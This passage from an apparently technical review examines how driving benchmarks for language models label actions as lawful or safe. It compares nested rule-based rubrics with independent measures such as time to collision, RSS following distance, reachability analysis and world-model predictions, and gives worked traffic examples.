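When there is no sign, a driver at a red light may by default make the near-side turn in Boston but not in Singapore. DriveReg's example can catch a model that applies the American rule for right turns everywhere. But a model that assumes red always means stop will pass without knowing anything about Singapore's rules. A better test would show the near-side turn in both cities, with and without the relevant sign.

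Exceptions often have their own conditions. In another DriveReg scene, the ego vehicle is turning right on red at a junction where no sign prohibits the turn, but a pedestrian is crossing in front. The exception permits the turn only if the driver yields, so turning without yielding is non-compliant.

Other exceptions depend on numbers that a photograph doesn't show. Singapore's rules on traffic signs, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, prohibit crossing the stop line on amber unless the vehicle is so close that it cannot safely stop. A car doing 50 km/h may continue if it is 15 metres from the line when the light changes, but it must stop if it is 60 metres away on a dry road, because it has room to do so. Annotators need the car's speed and its distance from the line to label "go forward at current speed" in such a scene.

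### When two rules conflict

Ma and colleagues designed DriveCombo (CVPR 2026) to test models on scenes where several rules apply at once. A language model split the driving manuals and traffic codes of the United States, China, Britain, Japan and Australia into small rules, and people checked its work. Each rule links a situation to an action, as in "when warning lights flash, the driver must yield to emergency vehicles". Its norm type records whether the driver may, must or must not take the action.

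A program then pairs rules about the same type of action. Two rules conflict if one obliges the driver to take the action and the other forbids it:

$$\{n_j, n_k\} = \{\text{obligatory}, \text{forbidden}\}$$

Here $n_j$ and $n_k$ are the norm types of the two rules. A separate test covers speed limits, which conflict if no speed satisfies both, such as a minimum of 110 km/h and a maximum of 30 km/h in fog. A language model discards pairs that could not occur in the same scene. Level 1 questions use single rules, Levels 2 to 4 use compatible pairs, and Level 5 uses conflicting pairs.

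This test for conflicts is easy to automate, but it misses some conflicts. For example, when an ambulance is behind a driver at a red light, one rule requires the driver to give way and another forbids crossing the stop line. If the program classifies these rules under different types of action, it will never pair them.

When the model splits the text into rules, it can also lose exceptions, such as the one in the Highway Code for crossing a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle. Under DriveCombo's definition, "must not" and "may" are compatible, and the correct answer has to satisfy both rules. The driver would then have to wait behind a parked van, which British law does not require. To avoid this, the model has to include the exception in the prohibition.

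Some of the conflicts it finds are not real. In one Level 5 question, the navigation system directs the driver to turn right. One rule requires vehicles turning right to move into the right-turn lane, and another forbids changing lanes when this would impede other vehicles. The driver can obey both by going straight and taking another route, because the first rule applies only to drivers who turn.

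For a Level 5 question, the correct answer follows the rule with the higher priority. The order, as given by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for DriveCombo*, is:

1. pedestrian safety
2. giving way to emergency vehicles
3. directions from people controlling traffic on site
4. traffic lights
5. traffic signs
6. road markings
7. right of way between vehicles
8. defensive driving
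9. emergency exceptions

Applying the order also takes judgement. In another question, a crash blocks the ego vehicle's lane, someone has put out traffic cones, and the line to the left is solid. One rule forbids crossing the line, but another requires drivers to change lanes when an accident or temporary traffic control alters the permitted direction. If the cones count as on-site control, the duty to change lanes ranks third and the ego vehicle should cross the line, but if the situation counts as an emergency exception, that duty ranks last and the vehicle should stay in its lane.

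### Can one priority order serve five countries?

Ma and colleagues cite China's Road Traffic Safety Law and the regulations that implement it for their ranking of nine categories. Article 38 of the law puts the directions of traffic police above signals, but neither text contains the full ranking, so it is the researchers' own synthesis, even for China.

Some of DriveCombo's order applies well elsewhere. Police directions override traffic lights in many countries. But in Britain, a driver giving way to an emergency vehicle must still obey a red light. If these two rules conflicted in a question about Britain, DriveCombo's order would make running the red light the correct answer, even though it is illegal.

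A single priority order therefore cannot test compliance in all five countries. The benchmark already has separate rules for each country and names the country in every question, so its designers could add a priority order for each. Where a country's law doesn't settle a conflict, they should leave the question out.

The order also mixes safety into a test meant to cover rules, because it puts pedestrian safety first whatever the law says. However, the language model that writes the questions is instructed to avoid making the safest option automatically correct, so that "safest" and "most compliant" can differ. This is valuable in a test that treats the two criteria separately. But for Level 5, the instructions also call for borderline scenes that do not fully satisfy the conditions of any single rule. Arguably, neither rule binds the driver in such a scene, so there is no conflict to settle.

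To check the benchmark, Ma and colleagues asked 30 human drivers to answer 100 randomly selected questions from each level. The drivers' accuracy exceeded 98%, so the answer key probably contains few obvious mistakes. But if that figure is an average over all 500 questions, accuracy on Level 5 could have been as low as 90%. Ma and colleagues do not report which countries' rules the drivers knew. Drivers everywhere may feel that a car should move for an ambulance, even where crossing the line to do so is illegal. The drivers' agreement with the answer key is good evidence of what people consider right, but someone who knows the local law has to confirm what is legal.

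### Who gives the final verdict

In DriveReg, a language model reads the rules and writes the verdict with its reasons. *Enhancing Transparency and Compliance in Automated Decision-Making*, a 2025 workshop paper by Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, leaves the verdict to a reasoner written in Prolog, a programming language for formal logic. Language models first propose an action, search for the relevant rules and write database queries to find the facts those rules depend on. The reasoner then works out whether the action is lawful.

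Wang and colleagues worked with legal experts to turn German traffic law into 25 formal rules. Each rule states where and when it applies, who must follow it, what its exceptions are and what it requires or forbids. The reasoner checks the exceptions first, so it can determine, for example, that a driver may cross a solid line in a particular case.

The system was tested on 60 artificial scenes in which a stationary vehicle blocks a two-lane road. The correct action was to overtake, pass within the lane, make a U-turn or wait, sometimes with further requirements such as keeping a safe distance to the side. For comparison, the same language models were given the applicable rules as ordinary text, with four worked examples, and asked to reason step by step.

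With GPT-4o, the system with the reasoner had an F1 score of 94.7%, compared with 84.2% for the model alone. With GPT-3.5, the scores were 84.9% and 76.1%, so GPT-3.5 with the reasoner did about as well as GPT-4o alone. Without the reasoner, the language model sometimes left out a rule or reached a conclusion that contradicted its reasoning. It also had trouble with waiting, which the law rarely commands directly but requires by forbidding every other action.

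The comparison covers only part of the procedure, because both systems received the applicable rules and accurate data about the scene. Neither had to search a rulebook or interpret an image. Both models are also old, and a current one may make fewer logical errors. The language model on its own did better on scenes where overtaking was correct, partly because it tended to favour overtaking and partly because the other system wrote faulty queries.

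The drawback of a logical reasoner is that someone must first formalise the law. Wang and colleagues used 25 rules, while DriveReg's dataset covers 562. Formalising rules may still be worthwhile for a test with a fixed set of scenes, because annotators need to formalise only the rules that those scenes involve. A language model can draft the formal versions for a lawyer to correct. A free-text verdict makes more sense for a first pass over a large rulebook, with a person checking each citation.

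Checking citations is useful because a wrong label often contradicts its explanation. DriveCombo's instructions for generating questions include a sample about an ambulance approaching from behind. The sample marks B, maintaining speed, as correct, but its explanation cites the duty to yield under Chinese law and supports A, pulling over. Someone who saw only the letter could not tell that the label was wrong. However, Ma and colleagues have three language models check each finished question and its explanation, and people review 5% of those that pass.

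A logical reasoner can show exactly which rules and facts led to its verdict, but those facts can be wrong. Wang and colleagues' system treats any fact it has not retrieved as false, so if the query about oncoming traffic fails, it may approve overtaking into the path of another car. Test designers can prevent this by making the program record a missing fact as "unknown". If the label depends on that fact, annotators should determine it or remove the scene from the compliance test.

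## Deciding whether an action is safe

DriveReg's safety label builds on its compliance label. Cai and colleagues count an action as safe if it satisfies the mandatory rules and any safety guidelines that the search returned. Let $g(a)$ be 1 if action $a$ obeys all the retrieved guidelines and 0 if it breaks one. The safety mark is then a product:

$$l_s(a) = l_c(a) \times g(a)$$

The product is 1 only when both factors are 1, which is why no action can be safe but non-compliant. This makes half of DriveReg's selection rule redundant, because the actions that are both compliant and safe are simply the safe ones:

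$$\{a : l_c(a) = 1 \text{ and } l_s(a) = 1\} = \{a : l_s(a) = 1\}$$

A reader can use the compliance mark to tell whether an unsafe action breaks the law or only goes against advice, but the mark never changes which actions the system returns. If the search finds no guidelines, $g(a)$ is 1 for every action and the two labels are identical.

### For and against the nested rubric

A nested rubric is easy to apply because annotators need only the scene and the rulebook. Anyone who doubts an "unsafe" label can check the sentence in the rulebook that supports it. The rubric also never rewards law-breaking, so a developer who trains a model to earn "safe" labels gains nothing by teaching it to speed on empty roads. Since the definition rules out "safe but non-compliant", a program can flag that pair of labels as a mistake. This check is useful in DriveReg, where a language model assigns both labels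 and could make them conflict.

The main objection to the rubric is that it measures obedience to advice, which is only loosely related to risk. For example, one driver might speed up slightly 80 metres before an empty crosswalk, and another might accelerate hard 10 metres before it. The second driver takes a much bigger risk, but advice to take care near crosswalks contains no number to distinguish them.

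The label also depends on which guidelines the search returns. Rules and guidelines share DriveReg's five search results. Some of the dataset's hard scenarios have three or more applicable rules, which leaves at most two results for guidelines if each rule takes up one sentence. If the search leaves out a guideline, an action that it would have ruled out is labeled "safe", although nothing on the road has changed. Annotators can avoid this by collecting all the relevant guidelines for each scene beforehand. They would still be measuring compliance with a manual, so more actions would be labeled unsafe in a city with a more detailed manual, even if the roads were identical.

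An independent rubric needs another test of risk. Researchers have used physical thresholds, calculations of where a car could go, predictions of what would happen next, and human judgement.

### Time to collision

Time to collision, or TTC, is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speed and course. For a car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

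$$\text{TTC} = \frac{x_{lead} - x_{ego}}{v_{ego} - v_{lead}}$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind one travelling at 10 metres per second, has a time to collision (TTC) of 3 seconds. To label an action as safe or unsafe, a program predicts how both vehicles would move if the ego vehicle took that action, finds the lowest TTC during that movement and compares it with a threshold.

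Researchers choose the threshold for the lowest time to collision (TTC), and their choices differ. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark for language models, classifies a simulated run as unsafe below 0.5 seconds and as a near miss below 1 second. *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) uses 1.5 seconds, the value at which software from the US Federal Highway Administration counts a traffic conflict. An action with a lowest TTC of 1.2 seconds is therefore dangerous under the threshold in *Jev with Foresight* but does not count as a near miss in *AgentDrive*.

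A time-to-collision (TTC) threshold of 0.5 seconds would often mark an action as unsafe only once braking could no longer prevent the crash. If the car ahead holds its speed, the braking needed to avoid hitting it is the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a TTC of 0.5 seconds, the car would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, it would need a moderate 3.3 metres per second squared.

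TTC also misses some dangerous situations. Two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, 5 metres apart, have no TTC because the gap isn't closing, but they will almost certainly crash if the one in front brakes. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that TTC and related measures treat only road users on a collision course as critical. *HERMES* (2026) notes that TTC can also raise a false alarm when a driver is already taking evasive action, and recommends combining several measures.

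### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving that covers the case TTC misses. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that absolute safety is impossible, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot escape if they all swerve into it. RSS instead requires that a car never cause a collision and that it leave room for reasonable mistakes by others.

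For a car following another, the mistake to allow for is sudden braking. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it reasonably might, while the rear car speeds up until its driver or software reacts and then brakes only moderately. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is:

$$d_{min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \frac{1}{2} a \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2 b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{max}} \right]_+$$

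Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, and $a$ is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at $b_{min}$ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than $b_{max}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, acceleration is at most 2 metres per second squared, and braking is 4 behind and 8 ahead:

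- During the response time, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
- It then needs 21² ÷ 8 = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The front car stops in 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres.

The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. Any smaller gap is dangerous under RSS, even though TTC indicates no danger as long as the speeds are equal.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response, which means braking at $b_{min}$ or harder once the response time is over, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the one in front if the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{max}$. Annotators can therefore judge an action by the gap. If the gap is already too small, only firm braking is safe. Otherwise, an action is safe if the gap stays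 at or above $d_{min}$ for as long as the action lasts.

The answer depends heavily on the parameters. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites the same accelerations with a response time of 0.3 seconds, which shortens the safe gap to 34 metres. A response time of 1 second, more typical of a human driver, lengthens it to 56.5 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap in the first example would need to be 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that normal traffic would come to a halt if drivers allowed for this everywhere, so they want regulators to settle the values. Until regulators do, a rubric should state the values it uses.

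Annotators also need the gap and both speeds. A single photograph doesn't supply them, and a written scenario often leaves them out.

RSS formalises the duty of care in tort law, and one of its five informal principles, that right of way is "given, not taken", closely resembles the Massachusetts manual's advice about yielding. But its following distance doesn't depend on lane markings or speed limits, so an action can pass the distance test and still be unlawful.

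A larger concern is that "safe" in RSS means something close to "not to blame". If another driver cuts in recklessly and causes a crash, the ego vehicle's earlier actions can still count as safe. Another of the five principles partly addresses this by requiring a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. Blame is a reasonable criterion for testing who drove properly, but a poor one for predicting how often people get hurt.

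### Checking whether any safe path exists

Following distance covers only one kind of danger. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, use reachability analysis, which calculates everywhere a car could be at each future moment. Their system lets a language model choose from four speed actions (keep, accelerate, decelerate, stop) and three lane actions (follow the lane, move left, move right), which makes 12 combinations. It works as follows:

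1. The language model reads a description of the scene and ranks its best few combinations. The number it has to give is written κ, the Greek letter kappa.
2. A program turns each combination into a logical formula. For "accelerate and follow lane", acceleration must stay above 0.2 metres per second squared and the car must stay in its lane.
3. The program predicts where other road users will be and marks those areas as forbidden.
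4. For each time step, it calculates the positions and speeds that the ego vehicle could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding the forbidden areas.
5. If this set becomes empty before the end of the period, the combination fails. The car uses the highest-ranked combination that passes, or a fail-safe manoeuvre if none does.

In one example, the ego vehicle was approaching a junction at 7.7 metres per second, and the user had asked the system to "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right-hand lane. The reachable set shrank and was empty after 2.4 seconds, because the predicted position of the car ahead covered all of it. The second choice, moving right at a steady speed, also failed, but the third, slowing down in the current lane, passed.

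Lin and colleagues then added three German traffic rules to the check: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. The third choice now failed too, because the car was going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. The researchers describe this action as provably safe within the period but not "legally safe", a combination that DriveReg's definition does not allow.

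Reachability also gives a clear rule for coarse actions such as "decelerate". A combination passes if at least one way of carrying it out avoids a collision. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping out 30 metres ahead, "decelerate" would pass because hard braking would avoid a collision. The planner might still brake too gently, so the "safe" label is reliable only if the software restricts the planner to the reachable set, as SANDRA can do.

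Lin and colleagues measure the model's rankings in two ways. **Safe@κ** is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the κ combinations passes the check. **Top-κ accuracy** is the share in which the κ combinations include the recorded human driver's action. They tested both on 800 urban scenarios, using the recorded movements of other vehicles. They left out the traffic rules because many drivers in the data had broken them.

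A model can choose a safe action without doing what the human driver did, so agreement with the driver is a poor substitute for a safety label. In scenarios where the driver kept a steady speed, the first-ranked combination was safe 90.8% of the time but matched the driver's action only 51.8% of the time. Where the driver moved to the right-hand lane, it was safe 74.3% of the time and never matched the driver's action.

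GPT-4o averaged 99.8% on Safe@3 across three prompts for different driving styles, but Safe@3 is a generous measure. A model gets full credit for a scenario even if its first two choices would cause a crash, so it could score well by always listing "decelerate and follow lane" third. Safe@1 is the better measure for the choosing task, and comparing the model's choices with randomly chosen combinations would show how much the model contributes.

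Annotators can use a program to run the check on all 12 combinations without a language model, which would give every action in the set a safety label. Lin and colleagues found that running all 12 checks was quicker than waiting for the language model's answer.

The labels are only as accurate as the predictions of how other vehicles will move. The system can predict either each vehicle's most likely path or every movement it could make under certain assumptions. In simulated motorway driving with four lanes and dense traffic, the car completed 73.3% of runs without a collision when the check used likely paths, and 100% when it used every possible movement. Even then, it obeyed the rule against abrupt braking in only 14.3 of 30 time steps on average. Adding the traffic rules to the check raised this to 23.9 steps, but the car covered 70 metres instead of 89 and used its fail-safe action in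 27% of steps instead of 7%. Lin and colleagues attribute much of this to the simulator, which often starts vehicles too close together.

A passing result is also weaker evidence than a failing one. To save computing time, the program calculates a set somewhat larger than the true reachable set. An empty set proves that the action cannot work, but a non-empty one may contain only movements that a real car could not make. Assuming the worst about other drivers causes the opposite error, making safe situations look dangerous. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case in which a danger measure based on reachable sets stayed high after both vehicles had stopped.

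### Predicting what happens next

Another approach is to predict the outcome of each action and label the prediction. The predictor is often a world model, a program trained to forecast how a scene will develop after a given action.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reason–Imagine–Act*, have a language model pick a general action, such as speeding up or changing lane. Each action comes in a few strengths, such as soft, normal and hard. A world model predicts the next second for each strength, and a program gives each prediction a cost:

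$$C = p_{crit} + p_{dist} + p_{lane}$$

The term $p_{dist}$ is $(8 - d)^2$ when $d$, the smallest predicted distance to another road user in metres, is below 8, and zero otherwise. The term $p_{crit}$ adds 100 when $d$ is below 3. Together, they add 1 point at 7 metres, 16 at 4 metres and 136 at 2 metres. The last term penalises straying sideways, but allows more of it during lane changes. The car uses the strength with the lowest total penalty.

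The cost ranks options but doesn't establish whether the best one is safe. It also ignores speed. A car closing at 10 metres per second on another 19 metres ahead will still be 9 metres away after one second. Its distance cost is zero, although it will crash 0.9 seconds later unless someone reacts. Creeping past a slow car with 2 metres to spare has a distance cost of 136. Sun and colleagues partly compensate with emergency rules and a separate risk score that includes time to collision, but annotators who borrowed only the cost formula would get some badly wrong labels.

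In 1,000 simulated journeys, adding the world model as a check made driving smoother and raised the share of journeys that reached their destination from 30.2% to 51.1%. The number of journeys with collisions fell from four to two, but these numbers are too small to show an improvement. Stop-sign violations rose ninefold, from 0.01 to 0.09 per journey. The cars covered about 30% more of their routes, which is not enough to explain that increase. A plausible reason is that the cost formula has no term for stop signs.

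Qu and colleagues come closer to a true safety label for each action. Their car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or continue unchanged. For each option, a small language model trained as a world model predicts the movements of up to nine vehicles over two seconds. Ordinary code then checks for collisions, calculates the lowest time to collision (TTC), and marks any value below 1.5 seconds as "DANGER". Jev, a decision model that gives probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text, takes these results as input and chooses an action.

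In 500 simulated trials of motorway merging, Jev crashed in 26.0% when it had only a description of the scene and in 2.4% when it also had the predictions. A much simpler predictor, which assumes that every other vehicle keeps its speed and direction, reduced the rate to 2.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving Jev any reasonable forecast.

The choice of predictor matters more for the accuracy of the labels. Qu and colleagues compared the predictions with what happened in the simulator and in replayed recordings of real traffic:

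| Setting | Predictor | Dangerous actions detected | Safe actions marked dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic | world model | 94.6% | 2.9% |
| Simulated traffic | constant speed and direction | 89.1% | 6.1% |
| Replayed traffic | world model | 92.7% | 10.0% |
| Replayed traffic | constant speed and direction | 92.3% | 17.0% |

These error rates are acceptable for making a car drive cautiously but high for labels used to judge a language model's decisions. If one action in ten were dangerous, then in every 1,000 actions in replayed traffic, the world model would correctly flag about 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 safe ones. Nearly half of the "dangerous" labels would be wrong.

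The simpler predictor assumes that the driver behind will not brake, so it often wrongly predicts that slowing down will cause a rear-end collision. In the merging trials, when a passenger asked to stop, it marked slowing down as dangerous in 36% of decisions, compared with 9% for the world model.

If the scenes come from a simulator, annotators can run each action and record the outcome. Real recordings show only what followed the action the driver took, so someone has to model how other drivers would have reacted to the alternatives. Annotators should avoid using the same predictor as the system they are testing, because their labels would then miss the same dangers as the system.

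Any prediction also covers a limited time. At 20 metres per second, a car travels only 40 metres in two seconds, so a hazard further ahead may not affect the label. Sometimes every action is dangerous. In eight of the 12 crashes with the world model, a car was trapped near the end of the slip road, and the system had been predicting danger from every action for several steps. A yes-or-no label cannot identify the least bad action in such a scene, but annotators can mark it separately.

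### Asking what a careful driver would do

When a scene comes without speeds and distances, people can judge whether an action is safe. The usual benchmark is a "careful and competent" driver, the safety standard in Britain's draft principles. Annotators look at the scene and decide, for each action, whether such a driver with the same view of the road would consider the risk acceptably low.

Annotators need a fuller description of the benchmark to apply it consistently. The Department for Transport's call for evidence produced no clear definition, but the department grouped the behaviours respondents listed under five themes: vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to conditions. Including obeying traffic rules would make the safety label partly a measure of compliance, so an independent rubric should leave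 it out.

*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time, and warns that a driver who is too careful holds up traffic. An annotator who marks every action except slowing down as unsafe applies a stricter standard than the benchmark intends.

Another option is to define the driver by qualification. According to the department, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW has in mind a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Test designers could recruit such people as judges. Driving examiners are used to assessing other people's decisions and are more likely than ordinary drivers to share a standard.

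Regulators have also tried using a formula instead of a judge. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains two models of a competent and careful driver. Engineers simulate one of these drivers in a situation to decide whether a collision was preventable. In one model, the driver notices another car cutting in once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 1.15 seconds to react, then brakes hard if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. In the other model, the driver brakes more gradually, in proportion to the threat.

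In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. The first model braked later than the human driver in 27 cases and crashed in three of them. It didn't respond in another four. The second braked earlier than the human in 28 cases and never crashed. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model doesn't represent a careful driver, as it is meant to, and that the second seems overly careful.

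The comparison somewhat favours the human drivers, because in a near-crash the driver, by definition, avoided the crash. But a model of a careful driver should still handle situations that ordinary drivers survived. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) adds that the results of such tests also depend on how engineers reduce a real situation to a few numbers. Someone still has to decide what "careful" means when choosing a formula's parameters, even though the formula then gives the same answer every time.

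Human judges may also call a manoeuvre dangerous just because they know it is illegal. Test designers can reduce this bias by having different people label compliance and safety, or by collecting the safety labels first. Judges should also receive the speeds and distances when these are known, because nobody can reliably estimate a closing speed from a photograph.

### One scene under two rubrics

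Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right-hand lane of a German dual carriageway, 50 metres behind another car. Both are travelling at 20 metres per second, and the limit is 100 km/h. A solid line separates the two lanes. The left-hand lane is empty for several hundred metres in both directions, and no vehicle is behind the ego vehicle.

Germany's road traffic regulations forbid crossing the solid line. Section 4 also requires a gap that is generally large enough for the driver to stop safely if the car ahead brakes suddenly. The table shows the nested labels with and without Section 4 among the search results, next to labels based on the RSS distance with the parameters used earlier. Each action lasts one second.

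| Action | Nested rubric, section 4 missed | Nested rubric, section 4 found | RSS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go forward at current speed | safe | safe | safe |
| Go forward with acceleration | safe | **unsafe** | **unsafe** |
| Go forward with deceleration | safe | safe | safe |
| Change lane to the left | **unsafe** | **unsafe** | safe |

At a steady speed, the 50-metre gap exceeds the required 40.4 metres. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches 22 metres per second after one second. By then the gap has shrunk to 49 metres and the required gap has grown to about 52, so accelerating is unsafe. The nested rubric gives the same label only if the search finds section 4, which contains no number, and the annotator takes it to require roughly the same gap as RSS.

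A better search cannot remove the disagreement over the lane change. The manoeuvre is illegal, so it must count as unsafe under the nested rubric. It is still safe by the RSS distance, because the gap to the car ahead is large enough and the other lane is empty.

Independent rubrics can also give different results. With a TTC threshold of 1.5 seconds, all four actions would count as safe, because even after a second of acceleration the TTC is more than 24 seconds. The result can also depend on how long an action lasts. If the acceleration lasted only half a second, the required gap would be about 46 metres and the action would pass the RSS test, so a rubric should state the duration of each action.

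### Which definition to use

The nested rubric suits a test of whether a model can find and apply written rules and advice. It also works as a filter for a car that must never break the law on purpose. In a published result, "follows the rules and guidelines" would be a more accurate label than "safe".

To find out whether a model can tell danger from illegality, test designers need an independent rubric, since only then can a scene contain a safe but unlawful action. The best choice depends on what they know about each scene:

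- **Photographs or written descriptions without measurements:** trained human judges, with a written account of what "careful and competent" means.
- **One vehicle following another, with known speeds and distances:** the RSS distance, with its parameters stated.
- **Lane changes and junctions with a map and tracked vehicles:** reachability analysis, if the car's planner will stay within the reachable set.
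- **Merging and other situations where drivers react to each other:** direct simulation where possible, otherwise a world model with human checks of its labels.

Time-to-collision (TTC) works best for quickly finding suspicious cases in a large dataset. It shouldn't be the only test, because it misses a car following much too closely at the same speed as the car ahead. A label that combines TTC with the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) distance would catch both a fast approach and a small gap. Annotators could send cases where the two measures disagree to a human judge.

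## Building the scenarios and checking the labels

A model can do well on both labels while making only one judgement, because in most everyday scenes the lawful actions are also the safe ones. Suppose that 60% of the actions in a test are lawful and safe, 25% are unlawful and unsafe, 10% are lawful but unsafe, and 5% are unlawful but safe. A model that gets every compliance label right and repeats it as its safety label scores 85% on safety without considering risk. Test designers can detect such a model only with scenes where the two labels differ.

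### Changing one fact at a time

One way to create these scenes is to write four versions of the same scene, varying one fact that affects only compliance and another that affects only safety. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 km/h on a straight road, and the action is "go forward with acceleration", which in this rubric means speeding up to 40 km/h. The speed limit is either 50 or 30 km/h. The roadside is either open grass with nobody in sight, or a row of parked cars from which a ball has just rolled out 35 metres ahead.

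| | Open roadside | Ball from between parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit 50 km/h** | lawful and safe | lawful but unsafe |
| **Limit 30 km/h** | unlawful but safe | unlawful and unsafe |

The safety labels follow from stopping distances. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches 40 km/h about 16 metres short of the ball, but a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard needs about 20 metres to stop for a child. At a steady 25 km/h, the car would have about 20 metres left at the same moment and need only 10 to stop. The ball doesn't change the compliance label as long as the rubric leaves out general duties of care. Under a nested rubric, the bottom left version counts as unsafe, so only the top right version gets different labels for compliance and safety.

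Matched versions also stop a model from relying on keywords. If every scene with a ball is dangerous, a model can pass by reacting to the word "ball". A fifth version, with the ball lying still behind a garden fence, would catch that.

To write more scenes that are lawful but unsafe, designers can look in driver's manuals for advice that no statute requires drivers to follow, or start from accidents. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses a language model to help reconstruct near-accidents from real collision reports. It describes each scene in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenarios, and a program then generates many versions with different parameters. Designers could use the same method to find the speed or distance at which a label changes. Many collisions involve breaking a rule, though, so a good share of the scenes based on them will be both unlawful and unsafe.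 Scenes that are unlawful but safe are easier to write from the rulebook. Designers can pick a rule, work out which danger it guards against, and describe a scene in which that danger is visibly absent.

### How Cai and colleagues built DriveReg's scenarios

Cai and colleagues wrote 360 of DriveReg's 500 scenarios and took the other 140 from real driving. They wrote 100 normal and 20 hard scenarios each for Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles. The dataset covers 562 rules, compared with 24 to 54 in the three earlier datasets that the paper lists.

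The normal scenarios are meant to cover every category and section of a city's rulebooks, and each involves one or two straightforward rules. The Boston set has 20 scenarios on right of way, 15 on intersections, 15 on pedestrians, 11 on special driving situations and 10 on pavement markings. It also has 8 each on service vehicles, on passing, and on signs and signals, and 5 on roadworks. These counts follow the rulebooks, so they don't reflect how often a situation occurs on the road or how dangerous it is. Results for the small categories are weak evidence on their own, since getting one of the five roadworks scenarios wrong lowers that category's result by 20 percentage points.

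Hard scenarios involve rules specific to the region, or complex conditions in which three or more rules apply, such as a school bus at an intersection where the signals have failed. "Hard" therefore refers to the legal rules, so a scene with one simple rule and a borderline speed would count as normal even if annotators struggled to agree on whether the action was safe.

For the real scenes, Cai and colleagues selected front-camera images in which traffic rules meaningfully influenced what the vehicle should do. The Boston and Singapore images come from nuScenes, and the Los Angeles ones from the team's own test drives. Selecting images this way is sensible for testing knowledge of rules, though it probably leaves out many lawful but unsafe scenes, because a street with a ball rolling into it may have no relevant sign, signal or marking.

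The dataset in the 2024 version of the paper was much smaller:

| | 2024 version | AAAI-26 version |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | 30, for Boston | 360, for three cities |
| How they were chosen | likely to be difficult for human or automated drivers | coverage of the rulebooks, plus 20 hard cases per city |
| Real scenes | 35, from nuScenes | 140, from nuScenes and the team's own drives |

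In 2024, the researchers also screened the real scenes for repetition, keeping a scene only if it involved a different rule or if something in it changed how the same rule applied. This matters in a small dataset because ten images of the same red light test little more than one.

The larger dataset covers many rules but probably has few scenarios for each. If all 562 rules appear, the average rule appears in only one or two scenarios, too few to tell whether a model knows the rule or guessed correctly.

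It is also unclear how often the two labels differ. The paper prints only seven of the 76 scenario-action pairs in the 2024 version. Three are compliant and safe, and four are neither, so a model could always give the same answer for both labels and still get all seven right.

### What to publish with the labels

Cai and colleagues' conference paper doesn't report the number of actions in each of the four cells, which is the most useful information to publish about such a dataset. It also doesn't identify the annotators or report how often they agreed. Anyone who wants to reuse the labels could check the paper's extended version and code repository for these details.

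The totals that Zhang and colleagues publish in Commit2Drive are enough to work out the four cells, which they do not print. Their program takes a moment from a driving simulator and considers four speed decisions: stop, slow, keep and accelerate. The simulator's expert driver made one of these decisions. For each of the others that is physically possible, the program moves the car along the same path at a different speed for three seconds. It then checks whether the car would hit anyone if the other road users moved as they did in the recording, and whether any of three rules about red lights and stop signs forbids the decision. Zhang and colleagues call a decision admissible if it passes both checks.

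| Alternatives to the expert's decision, training data | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule forbids it** | 334,315 (79.2%) | 46,835 (11.1%) |
| **A rule forbids it** | 39,096 (9.3%) | 1,895 (0.4%) |

The two checks fail at almost entirely different moments, so the compliance result would be a very poor substitute for the collision result. The 39,096 forbidden decisions without a collision are not all safe. They consist of keeping speed or accelerating towards a red light or stop sign, and the junction, where the danger lies, may be more than three seconds ahead. A table like this needs a note explaining the safety test.

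Readers also need to know who the annotators were and how well they knew the local rules. If the people who designed a system also wrote the labels, they can misread a rule the same way in both. The "not compliant" label in DriveReg's T-intersection scenario rests on advice from the driver's manual, a mistake that an outside annotator working from the statute could have caught.

### How far annotators agree

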